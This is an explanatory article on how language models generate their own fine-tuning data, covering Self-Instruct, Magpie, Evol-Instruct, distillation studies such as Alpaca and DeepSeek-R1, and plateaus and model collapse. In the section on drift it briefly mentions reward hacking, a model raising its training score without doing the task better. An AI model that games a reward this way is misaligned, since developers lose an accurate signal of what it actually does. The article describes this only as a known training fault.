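# Can language models generate their own fine-tuning data? Self-instruction, AI feedback and where the loops stall

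## What does it mean for a language model to make its own training data?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It writes text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities, and developers can train a model on that text much as they would on text from people. Training examples are called self-generated data when the model being trained wrote them. Synthetic data is the broader term for training examples written by any model. Training on examples from a different, usually stronger model is called distillation. The model that writes the examples is the teacher, and the model being trained is the student. In self-training, the same model is both teacher and student.

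The literature uses the word "self" more loosely. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuous human supervision and in which each pass builds on the one before. This definition allows teacher models, reward models and separate verifiers, so a small model that repeatedly learns from a much larger one could count as self-improving. That breadth is convenient for a survey, but it groups together cases that need different explanations. We expect a model to improve when it learns from a better teacher, but it is less obvious why a model would improve by learning from its own output.

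### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model processes a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and its parameters shift to give more probability to the token that actually comes next. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents and poor at answering questions. Given the prompt "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?", it may well continue with "How long for a hard yolk? Can I boil eggs straight from the fridge?", because many web pages contain such lists of questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a base model prompted with a question about the capital of France continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

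Instruction tuning fixes this. Developers collect pairs of an instruction and a good response, such as the egg question and "About six minutes in boiling water, then straight into cold water", and continue next-token training on them. Training now counts only errors on the response tokens, so the model learns to answer questions rather than ask them. Lambert estimates that around a million prompts are enough and that returns diminish quickly beyond that.

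The tuned model can give a different answer each time someone samples from it. Suppose it also writes "Boil it for twelve minutes", which makes a hard yolk. A person who sees both answers marks the six-minute one as better, and the prompt with its two marked answers is a preference pair. The better answer can still be wrong, since the same person would pick twelve minutes over twenty.

From many such pairs developers train a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The standard training rule is the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

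P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. A lead of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, and a tie gives 0.5. Training minimises −log P for the choices people made. Afterwards, the reward model can score an egg answer that no person has rated.

In reinforcement learning, the language model writes several answers to the egg question, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely and those of low-scoring answers less likely. The score only approximates what people want, so developers usually add a penalty for moving far from a frozen copy of the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the language model on the preference pairs without a separate reward model.

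A judge model, which is a language model prompted with grading instructions, can replace the person who compares answers. One early template that Lambert reprints contains the user's question and two answers, with instructions to give a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or tie, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. AI feedback consists of judgments like these, used where developers once used human ones.

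An outside check is a test that does not depend on the trained model's own judgment. It can be the known result for a sum, a set of tests for a program, or a proof checker for a proof. For the egg example, it would be boiling an egg and cutting it open, which no training pipeline does. Many other everyday requests also lack an outside check during training.

### One round and the choices behind it

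Almost every method that trains a model on its own output repeats the same steps in each round. M(t) is the model at the start of round t.

1. Take a set of prompts and sample one or more answers to each from M(t).
2. Select: keep some answers, drop others, or rank them into preference pairs.
3. Train on what remains. The result is M(t+1).
4. Start again with M(t+1).

Four choices determine what data the round produces. People may write the prompts, or the model may write them from a small human-written seed set, as in Self-Instruct. M(t) or a teacher writes the answers. Developers may keep every example, let the model judge which to keep, or use an outside check. They can then replace the data each round or accumulate it by adding the new examples to the old.

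The four main cases differ in who writes the answers and what selects them. In all four, the prompts may come from people or from a model, and old data may be kept or discarded.

| Case | Who writes the answers | What selects them | With the egg question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | A different, usually stronger model | Varies | The larger model's "six minutes" goes into the data |
| Own unchecked output | The model in training | Nothing | "Twelve minutes" goes in along with the rest |
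| Own judged output | The model in training | Its own verdicts, or agreement among its answers | The model compares its answers and keeps the one it rates higher |
| Own output, checked from outside | The model in training | Answer key, tests, proof checker | Somebody boils the egg |

*On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) uses about as little human input in each round as any method does. The input is a list of topic names such as "college mathematics". Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, writes a question on the topic together with a worked solution and an answer. It then solves the question again without seeing its earlier solution, and also solves a paraphrase of the question. If either result differs from the original answer, the pipeline discards the question. The model also attempts each surviving question several times, and the pipeline discards questions on which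 every attempt agrees with the stored answer, because they would teach the model little. In terms of the four choices, the model writes both the prompts and the answers, agreement with itself selects them, and new data replace old in each round.

Selecting the training data improved the model's score in this experiment. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the model started at 37.5% and reached 42.7% with unfiltered data. Solving each question again raised the score to 45.4%, and dropping the easy questions raised it to 47.7%.

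The four choices do not settle how the model learns from the selected data, which also matters. When Sick and colleagues fine-tuned the model directly on the answers it had generated, MMLU rose by 0.8 points. They got the 10.2-point gain from the same data by giving the stored solution as a hint to a slowly updated copy of the model. The model in training saw only the question and learned to match the copy's next-token probabilities. A wrong answer does less harm as a hint than as a training target.

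### Why developers do it

The plainest reason to have a model make its own training data is that human data is expensive. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs at least a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while a label from a strong model costs less than a cent. He describes a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as a smaller one. Delivery takes weeks, and buyers should expect to throw out much of the early batches. Finer labels cost even more. Sick and colleagues cite a mathematics dataset that needed about 800,000 human judgments on individual solution steps. They also cite an open collection of conversations that drew on more than 13,000 volunteers.

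Demand for fine-tuning data has meanwhile grown. By Lambert's count, the Alpaca dataset of 2023 held 52,000 model-written examples and some 10 million training tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, holds over a million examples and on the order of 10 billion tokens. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) also motivates the whole line of work with the worry that available text may run out. Yang and colleagues add that human labels become less informative once a model is as good as the people who label its answers. That argument is more speculative than the argument about cost, and it applies to fewer tasks.

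According to Lambert, model-written data have largely replaced human data for instruction tuning. For preference pairs, academic results look comparable with either kind of data, but the leading laboratories still treat human labels as a competitive advantage.

### The puzzle

The idea is older than language models. Researchers trained a classifier on a few labelled examples, had it label a large unlabelled collection, kept the labels it gave with high confidence (pseudo-labels) and trained it again on the enlarged set. This often helped, but it could also reinforce the classifier's early mistakes.

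Why should it help at all? Suppose M(t) answers the egg question with "six minutes" 70% of the time and "twelve minutes" 30% of the time. Sample ten thousand answers, keep every one, and train on them. The data contain the two answers at about 70 to 30, and the model that fits such data best is one that answers 70 to 30. In general, if p is the old model's distribution over texts and q the new one's, the average loss of q on samples from p is

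H(p) + KL(p‖q),

where H(p) is the entropy of the old model's output, which q cannot change, and KL measures how far q is from p. The loss is smallest when q equals p. Perfect training on unselected output would return the model one started with, and real training, on a finite sample, returns it with some random error. Yet Gemma gained ten points on MMLU from questions it had set itself.

One explanation is that training brings out abilities the model already has. Lambert calls this the elicitation view. His example is OLMoE, an open model whose average on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its makers redid only the later training stages. The Gemma results fit this view fairly well. The starting model scored 37.5% on MMLU when it had to answer at once and 69.9% when it could first write out its reasoning, so it already had much of the relevant knowledge. Self-training raised the score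 for immediate answers by ten points and the score with reasoning by only 1.2. Sick and colleagues say that their method can only amplify existing knowledge. Lambert expects the elicitation view to hold for light training but doubts it for the compute-heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models.

Alternatively, the loop may import information from elsewhere. A stronger teacher is an obvious source, but the seed set, the list of topics, the wording of the judge's prompt and an answer key are easier to overlook. Sick and colleagues remark that across the usual training methods external supervision is "relocated rather than removed". Their own loop uses topics they chose by hand, and they compared different numbers of rounds by MMLU score, which depends on human-written answers. They list a stopping rule that needs no labels as future work.

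The remaining candidate is computation spent on search and selection. Say a model is right in 30 of 100 attempts, and a filter passes 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Then 24 right and 14 wrong answers survive, and the data are 63% right. Training on them moves the model towards answers it could already produce, but produced too rarely. The gain depends on the filter passing right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, because equal rates would leave the share at 30%. The model must also produce some right answers to begin with. Lambert holds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models. If that is true of a given task, a model can usefully filter its own work.

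These explanations can all be true of one system, but they lead to different predictions. If the gain comes mostly from elicitation, a little data should be enough, and errors in it should do limited harm. When Sick and colleagues switched off their filters and replaced three quarters of the stored answers with wrong ones, the model still ended 3.3 points above its starting score (direct fine-tuning on such answers left it 4.4 points below). A gain from imported information should shrink when developers withdraw the outside source, and a gain from search should grow with the number of attempts per prompt and the accuracy of the filter.

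### Plateau, drift and collapse

A loop has reached a plateau when further rounds or more data bring no measurable gain on a test not used in training. Gemma's MMLU score was 43.1% after three rounds, 47.7% after seven, and 46.2% after both twelve and twenty. Repeated runs with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so the drop after round seven is small and the score after it is steady. Larger rounds did not help either, as 570 questions per round gave a slightly lower score than 285.

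Drift is a gradual change in a model's outputs that the training score does not show. Answers to the egg question might grow from one line to a page, or all begin with the same phrase, while the judge's scores keep rising. Developers can detect this by tracking average length, the variety of wording across many samples, and scores on skills outside the training topics. Tests of outside skills revealed a related side effect in the Gemma experiments. Training on a mixture of academic and commonsense topics raised scores on both target tests, but accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 56.5% to 48.0%. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey, lists distributional drift, self-reinforcing mistakes and reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task better) among the faults that can build up over rounds.

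Model collapse is the progressive loss of the original data distribution, starting with rare cases. For example, a base model's training data may include only a few documents explaining that eggs take longer to boil at high altitude because water boils at a lower temperature there. If none of the answers sampled to train the next model mention this, that model gives the fact less probability. After some rounds the fact may be gone, even though the ordinary answer of about six minutes still reads well. Loss on held-out human-written text, especially its unusual parts, is therefore a better measure of collapse than fluency, and it rises from round to round. Lambert associates collapse mostly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model, and considers it largely avoidable by mixing in human data, using varied teachers, removing duplicates and applying strong filters.

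## How does a model write its own instructions, and how well does this work?

Instruction tuning needs tasks that vary in subject and form, and people find it hard to invent them in bulk. In 2022 most public collections were academic datasets with instructions added. They contained many classification problems and few everyday requests such as drafting an email. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) instead had the largest version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters and no training beyond pretraining, write both the tasks and the answers, and then fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.

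### The Self-Instruct pipeline

The process starts with 175 seed tasks that the researchers and their labmates wrote, each with one instruction and one worked example. The program adds new tasks to the same pool as the seeds and repeats these steps until the pool is large enough.

1. Write instructions. The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by the model, and prints them as a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The list breaks off at "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues it.
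2. Sort them. Another prompt shows 31 instructions, each marked as a classification task or not, and GPT-3 fills in the mark for the new one. A classification task is one with a small set of possible answers.
3. Write an example. GPT-3 writes an input, if the task needs one, and an output.
4. Filter. Simple rules remove repetitive and malformed material, and the rest goes into the pool.

A base model can do the first step, writing new instructions, because continuing a list is ordinary next-token prediction. Later methods in which a model judges its own answers also generate new prompts this way.

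The sorting matters because classification tasks need their examples written in a different order. For most tasks, GPT-3 writes the input first and then the output. When it did this for a task that asks whether a sentence contains a grammatical error, it usually wrote a correct sentence, so nearly every example had the same label. A model could fit such data by always giving that label, without reading the sentence. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 list the possible labels first and then write an input for each one.

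The filter compares each new instruction with those already in the pool by ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. It uses the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, with or without other words in between. If this series has L words and the texts have m and n words, then

ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

The filter scores two instructions by the longest series of words they share in the same order. If that series has L words and the instructions have m and n words, the score is the harmonic mean of L/m and L/n, which equals 2L/(m + n). A new instruction is accepted only if it scores below 0.7 against every existing one. "Explain how to boil an egg" and "Explain how to peel an egg" have six words each and share five, "explain how to … an egg", so they score 10/12, or 0.83. Because the filter compares only wording, it would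 reject the second instruction, although peeling is a different task. It would accept "What is the right way to cook an egg", which asks for nearly the same thing as the first, because the two share only "to … an egg" and score 6/15, or 0.4.

Other rules drop instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions of unusual length, duplicate examples, examples that pair the same input with different outputs, and outputs that merely repeat the input. None of these rules tests whether an answer is right, so Self-Instruct trains a model on its own unverified output.

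The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples and cost about $600 in OpenAI fees. One of the researchers then checked 200 instructions with one example each. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was acceptable in 58%. All three met these criteria in 54% of cases.

### What GPT-3 gained, and where the gains levelled off

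Wang and colleagues tested the tuned model on 119 unfamiliar tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a large human-made collection of language tasks. They again used ROUGE-L, this time to compare the model's output with a reference answer on a scale of 0 to 100. Tuning raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. InstructGPT-001, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned on human-written data, scored 40.8. GPT-3 tuned on a similar amount of data from T0, an earlier project built on human-curated datasets, scored 37.9.

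The gain of 33 points overstates how much GPT-3 learned. Before tuning, it tended to repeat itself and not stop, which greatly lowers a ROUGE-L score. If the right answer is one word and the model writes that word followed by 99 others, it scores about 2 out of 100. T5-LM, which has a sixteenth of the parameters and was not instruction-tuned either, scored 25.7 on the same test. Much of GPT-3's improvement probably came from giving a short answer and then stopping.

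The human ratings are better evidence. The researchers wrote 252 new tasks closer to what users want, and rated anonymised answers on a four-level scale. If answers with minor flaws count as acceptable, the tuned GPT-3 was 5% behind InstructGPT-001 and well ahead of GPT-3 tuned on public human-made datasets. The raters were on the research team, but two of them, rating independently, agreed well on which answers were acceptable.

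More data of the same kind soon brought little improvement. Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes and found that human ratings almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, under a third of the set. On Super-NaturalInstructions, performance plateaued after only a few hundred. They then kept all the instructions and inputs but had InstructGPT-003, a stronger OpenAI model, write new outputs, which turned the method into distillation. GPT-3 tuned on this version did 10% better, so the tasks could evidently still teach it something, and the quality of its own answers had limited what it learned.

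### How can data that are nearly half wrong help?

Under the previous section's argument, a model that fits its own unselected output perfectly should end up where it started. Self-Instruct avoids this because GPT-3 generated the data under different conditions from those it was tested in. Its prompt contained worked examples of other tasks when it wrote the answers, but only the instruction when it was tested after tuning. Training therefore made its default behaviour more like the behaviour it had previously shown only when given examples, and this requires no new knowledge.

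The 46% of examples counted as flawed also includes those with only one flawed part. One instruction asked for a story built from a list of words, but no list followed. GPT-3 wrote a coherent story anyway, which is still a reasonable example of how to respond to a request for a story. *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a similar dataset, in which 113 of the 200 examples checked were correct. One faulty example promised a list of countries and capitals but supplied only a clue about a capital on two continents. The output was Istanbul, Turkey, which is on two continents, although Turkey's capital is Ankara.

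Other examples are bad. GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with Python code. But such errors vary from one example to the next, while almost all examples have a task followed by a response of roughly the right kind, and then end. Fine-tuning strengthens what the examples have in common. This reasoning works for the form of an answer but much less well for its content, as Gemma's losses from direct fine-tuning on mostly wrong answers showed. Errors in the same direction also do more harm than scattered ones, which is why the one-sided labels needed a remedy.

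### Does tuning teach anything beyond format?

If the elicitation view is right, very few examples should be enough. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues built LIMA, a set of 750 selected answers from online forums and 250 examples they wrote themselves. Models tuned on these 1,000 examples followed instructions well. Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's abilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that tuning teaches it the style in which to use them.

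Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, obtained a similar result with far less care in choosing examples. They started from Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples that Stanford researchers generated with InstructGPT-003 and a version of Self-Instruct, and kept the 1,000 with the longest responses. They tuned Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on each set, and people preferred the answers of the model tuned on 1,000 examples in 71% of 425 judgments. With GPT-4 as judge, the same model won 46% of comparisons against a model tuned on LIMA and lost 28%. Model judges tend to favour long answers, but the LIMA model's answers were about as long. GPT-3.5 had graded most of the 1,000 examples only 3.5 out of 5 for quality. Even so, on tests of knowledge and reasoning the model did about as well as, or better than, models tuned on higher-graded examples or on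 LIMA. These results support the view that tuning draws on ability the base model already has.

The strongest version of the hypothesis, that only the style of the responses matters, fails a simple control. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) describes models tuned on a version of LIMA whose instructions look garbled to people but still carry meaning for a model. These models won 48.8% of comparisons with models tuned on the original, close to a tie. Models tuned with random or empty instructions did much worse, so a model also has to learn that the response depends on the instruction.

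A different objection concerns how quickly the benefit of extra data runs out. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, measured how often tuned models beat InstructGPT-003, as judged by GPT-4, and fitted the win rate w to the number of examples N:

w = α log N + C.

The coefficient α measures the improvement from each doubling of the data. It was 1.99 for Alpaca, 2.86 for LIMA-style data and 6.95 for the data that Li and colleagues selected for quality. Adding more of their data without selection brought no improvement. Their 65-billion-parameter model won 84% of comparisons after training on about 45,000 examples, against 63% for a LIMA model of the same size. A thousand examples, as in LIMA, therefore give a usable assistant but not the best one the base model can become.

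Programming needs even more data. NVIDIA found that coding took a substantial amount to improve, and its *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a tuning stage with about 800,000 programming examples. This stage raised the model's score on HumanEval, a set of small programming problems, from 57.3% to 70.7%. Some of that gain may again be elicitation, since the base model had already been trained on a lot of code, but a few pages of well-chosen answers are unlikely to have produced it. On balance, the format view explains the large jump from the first few thousand conversational examples, but it is less convincing for harder tasks.

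### What the later methods changed

Unnatural Instructions appeared in the same month as Self-Instruct and needed even fewer seeds. Honovich and colleagues used 15 examples in five groups of three, showing a model one group at a time and asking for a fourth example. The model sampled instructions and inputs for variety, but always took the most probable next token when writing outputs, for accuracy. This gave 68,478 examples, and automatic paraphrases of the instructions brought the total to 240,670. When only the training data differed, a model tuned on this set scored 18 points higher on a benchmark of hard reasoning tasks than one tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions. Wang and colleagues rightly class this as distillation, because the examples came from InstructGPT-002, which OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions, and were used to train T5, a smaller Google model.

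Lists of generated tasks contain too many easy ones, so Evol-Instruct, the method in *WizardLM* (2023), makes them harder. ChatGPT rewrote Alpaca's instructions over four rounds. Each time, it either made an instruction harder, by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, being more specific, requiring more reasoning steps or complicating the input, or it invented a new and rarer task in the same field. A rewrite could add at most 10 to 20 words, which kept the difficulty from jumping. The pipeline sent an instruction back for another try if the rewrite added nothing or if ChatGPT's answer was a short apology. The final set held 250,000 instructions. Human raters preferred a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA (the predecessor of Llama 2) tuned on 70,000 of them to a model of the same size tuned on 70,000 real ChatGPT conversations. ChatGPT was better overall, winning 41% of comparisons to 28%. Raters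 preferred the small model on the hardest questions, but these were only part of a 218-task test set.

Li and colleagues reversed the procedure and generated instructions for existing text, since the web is full of passages that would make good answers to the right question. They fine-tuned LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs to predict the instruction from the response, then applied it to 502,000 passages from web pages. A recipe on a cooking site might get the instruction "How do I make a soft-boiled egg?". Another copy of LLaMA, tuned on the same pairs in the normal direction, graded each new pair, and the researchers kept the highest-graded ones. Training on these improved the second model, which then graded all the candidates again, leaving about 42,000 pairs for the final training. The approach is often grouped with self-training, but people wrote every response. The argument that a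 model cannot gain from its own output therefore does not apply, because each round gives the model human text it may have learned poorly the first time.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, still used the model's own answers but changed the prompt that produces them. Their method, SELF-ALIGN, generates instructions much as Self-Instruct does, with 20 extra prompts for questions a model is likely to get wrong, such as those about future events. The 65-billion-parameter LLaMA then answers the questions with 16 principles and five worked examples in its prompt. Before each answer, it writes a note on which principles apply. If asked who will be president in a later year, it might note that its knowledge ends before then and that it should say so. Fine-tuning then uses the questions and answers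 without the principles, examples or notes.

The resulting model follows the principles without seeing them, and Sun and colleagues report that it did better on alignment benchmarks than the same model with the principles in its prompt. The method needed fewer than 300 lines of human-written text. The tuning also made the model's answers very short, so the researchers had to train it further on longer ones.

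*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) used no seeds. A chat model receives each conversation with special markers that show where the user's message begins and ends. Xu and colleagues gave Llama-3-Instruct, Meta's tuned chat model, only the marker that opens the user's turn. Because the model works by continuing text, it wrote what would plausibly come next, a user's question. They then had the model answer that question. Repeating this produced 3 million question-answer pairs from the 8-billion-parameter version and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version.

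Xu and colleagues' comparison of Magpie with Self-Instruct is also the best later test of Self-Instruct. They used the same 8-billion-parameter model to generate 100,000 examples with each method, then fine-tuned the Llama-3 base model on each set. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to compare a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's and corrects for the advantage of longer answers. The Magpie model won 20.2% of the time and the Self-Instruct model 7.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to Self-Instruct's seed tasks, because most of the generated instructions followed the patterns of those tasks. So Self-Instruct, which brought GPT-3 close to InstructGPT-001, looks weak when a better model writes the data and the test is harder.

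Magpie also reaches a plateau. Increasing the unfiltered data from 300,000 pairs to 3 million raised the win rate from 22.0% to 23.0%, a gain within the margin of error. With pairs written by the larger model, a filtered set of 300,000 gave a win rate of 25.1%, against 24.2% for the full million. The random questions also contained little mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model tuned on the filtered pairs scored 47.9%, far below Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 71.7%. Adding 150,000 instructions on mathematics, code and reasoning, which the researchers obtained by describing a specialised assistant in the prompt, raised the score to 63.1%.

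Magpie uses no seeds, but it still draws on outside information because it recovers some of what Llama-3-Instruct learned from the more than 10 million examples Meta tuned it on. Of the methods in the table, only Self-Instruct and SELF-ALIGN have one base model write both the instructions and the responses and then train that same model on them.

| Method | Human starting material | Writer of instructions | Writer of responses | Model trained |
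|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | GPT-3 | GPT-3 | GPT-3 |
| Unnatural Instructions | 15 examples | InstructGPT-002 | InstructGPT-002 | T5 |
| Evol-Instruct | Alpaca's seed tasks | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | LLaMA |
| Instruction backtranslation | 3,200 pairs and web pages | LLaMA | People | LLaMA |
| SELF-ALIGN | 195 prompts, 16 principles, 5 examples | LLaMA | LLaMA | LLaMA |
| Magpie | None beyond the writer's own training | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct | Llama-3 base |

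### Generated instructions in released models

By 2024 these techniques had moved from research projects into the training of large released models. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B is an unusually well documented example. Models generated more than 98% of the data for its instruction and preference tuning, and people supplied only about 20,000 examples, half for instruction tuning and half for preferences.

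NVIDIA planned what the prompts should cover instead of starting from random seeds. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, listed broad topics and then subtopics, for a total of 3,000 after some manual additions. It wrote questions and writing tasks on each, then made them more detailed because the first versions were usually very short. For mathematics and programming, it worked from about 29,000 keywords. Some prompts also included a requirement that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. For the 800,000 programming examples, NVIDIA combined Self-Instruct with rewriting in the style of Evol-Instruct, and had a model assess each instruction and its solution.

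The generated prompts were still easier than real ones. NVIDIA had Mixtral answer both kinds and scored the answers with a reward model. Answers to generated prompts scored higher on average, which NVIDIA takes as a sign that users ask harder and more complex questions. NVIDIA therefore added prompts from a public collection of a million real conversations.

The responses came from a series of teacher models. Mixtral wrote the first dialogues, which NVIDIA used to tune an early version of its own model. That version outperformed Mixtral and wrote the dataset for a later one. NVIDIA concludes that a teacher's ability doesn't limit its student's. The student did surpass its teacher in this experiment, but it started from a stronger base model than Mixtral's and its pretraining continued during the rounds, so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone. In the final stage, NVIDIA ran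 three rounds of preference training, each starting from the model the previous round produced. The first raised the score on IFEval, a test of following explicit constraints in instructions, from 61.7% to 78.2%. The second raised it to 79.9%, and the third left it unchanged, although mathematics scores still rose a little.

Xu and colleagues used the same approach for smaller models, releasing chat models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They tuned these models on 550,000 Magpie instructions with responses from Google's Gemma 2, then applied preference training. More recent work uses generated instructions to fill particular gaps. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes the tool NVIDIA uses to make targeted data for later Nemotron models. Its uses include generating prompts with verifiable constraints, executable queries and multi-step searches, and the generated records must pass task-specific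 filters.

Generated examples can also protect skills that further training would otherwise damage. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes additional tuning of open Nemotron models, partly on material about British culture. In a 4-billion-parameter model, this tuning lowered the score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, from 88.7% to 86.1%. Adding synthetic replay, model-written examples meant to preserve existing skills, raised it to 88.2%. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 85.8% to 81.7% and did not recover with the replay data, when it was 81.1%. Other settings changed between these runs, so the comparison is rough. For the final 120-billion-parameter model, the developers also added some of Nemotron's original training data and more instruction-following examples. That model followed instructions better than it had before the extra tuning.

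## What does a model gain by training on a stronger model's answers?

In distillation, a student can learn from answers it could not have written itself, so the objection that a model gains nothing from its own unselected output does not apply. How much the student learns is less clear. In early 2023, it seemed that a student could match its teacher for a few hundred dollars. A more careful study soon found that such students had mostly copied the teacher's style, but later work on mathematical reasoning found much larger gains.

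### Alpaca

Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford released the assistant Alpaca in March 2023. They prompted OpenAI's InstructGPT model text-davinci-003 with the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct as examples, and it generated 52,000 instructions with responses for less than $500 in fees. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on this data, which took three hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $100.

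Alpaca is a case of distillation because LLaMA generated none of this data. Alpaca benefited indirectly from OpenAI's own tuning, so its success provides little evidence about whether a model can improve itself.

The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with its teacher's on the everyday tasks from the Self-Instruct evaluation, without knowing which model had written each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true win rate could be anywhere between about 43% and 58%. The main weakness, which a larger sample would not have fixed, is that raters can see at once whether an answer is relevant and well written but have to look things up to find a factual error. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca often stated falsehoods, apparently more often than its teacher. For instance, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam rather than Dodoma.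 They called their evaluation preliminary, and it included no separate test of knowledge, reasoning or programming.

### Style and knowledge

Two months later, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, ran those tests on models trained on ChatGPT's output. They used two training sets, one broad and one narrow. The broad set had about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on a website, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on public chat channels. For the narrow set, they picked ten question-answer pairs from Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style. They trained GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, and varied the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

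About 70 crowd workers compared answers from ChatGPT and from students trained on the broad set, again without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But the students' scores on the benchmarks MMLU, Natural Questions and HumanEval stayed flat or fell after the same training. Using a larger base model improved the scores, while adding more training data did not.

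The results on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31, show how much the choice of data mattered.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad set | 10 | 15 |
| Narrow set, 6,000 examples | 22 | 27 |

Training on the narrow set closed almost two thirds of the gap between the larger student and ChatGPT. Part of this gain probably comes from format. The test requires an exact match with a reference answer, and the narrow set's answers are a few words long, while the broad set is full of long conversational ones. This difference would also help explain why training on the broad set lowered the scores.

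Gudibande and colleagues measured style separately. On prompts that ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also gave a list 13% of the time. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for ChatGPT itself when asked again. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's. The trained models also copied ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text.

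Style is easy to copy because nearly every training example displays it, whereas a given fact may appear in one example or none. The whole dataset was also about a thousand times smaller than LLaMA's pretraining text. An example that gives the capital of Tanzania teaches the student model at most that one capital. Training on such answers may even do harm. If the student model has not already learned the fact, the example trains it to state something confidently without any basis, and it may do the same with other questions. Gudibande and colleagues take this argument from earlier work and do not test it directly, but it is consistent with the mixture of confidence and error they found.

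"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that a student model could match ChatGPT only with a much better base model or an unwieldy amount of data. The paper tested only supervised training on answers collected by simple means, and it noted that better methods might work better.

### Learning to reason from a teacher

By 2025 developers had better base models and far more data. The new examples were reasoning traces, in which a teacher model works through a problem at length before answering, often trying an approach, checking it and starting again.

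A reasoning trace can teach more than an answer alone because it divides a hard step into easy ones. If the problem is 17 × 24, the answer alone is 408, which a small model must either memorise or compute in one step. A trace might contain 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 340 + 68 = 408. The student can probably do each of these steps already, and training makes it more likely to write them out in order. Traces don't help in this way with a fact like the capital of Tanzania, because a model that has never learned it cannot derive it. The success of reasoning traces is therefore compatible with the finding that imitation transfers little knowledge.

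The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a very large model, R1, to reason, mainly by reinforcement learning with checked answers. The company then fine-tuned smaller open models on about 800,000 examples from R1, about 600,000 of which involved reasoning. These smaller models came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families and ranged from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters.

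DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model directly by reinforcement learning, so the two methods can be compared. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, the distilled model solved 72.6% of the problems on a single attempt and the directly trained model solved 47.0%, according to the account of DeepSeek's results in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). The distilled models with 32 and 70 billion parameters also beat o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, in mathematics and coding, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025).

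The comparison leaves out the training needed to produce the teacher. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero, an earlier version of R1 with 671 billion parameters, from 15.6% to 77.9% on the same competition. Distillation passed much of that ability on to a model one twentieth the size. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) cites several later studies in which reinforcement learning worked well on small models, so one weak result doesn't mean that it fails on them.

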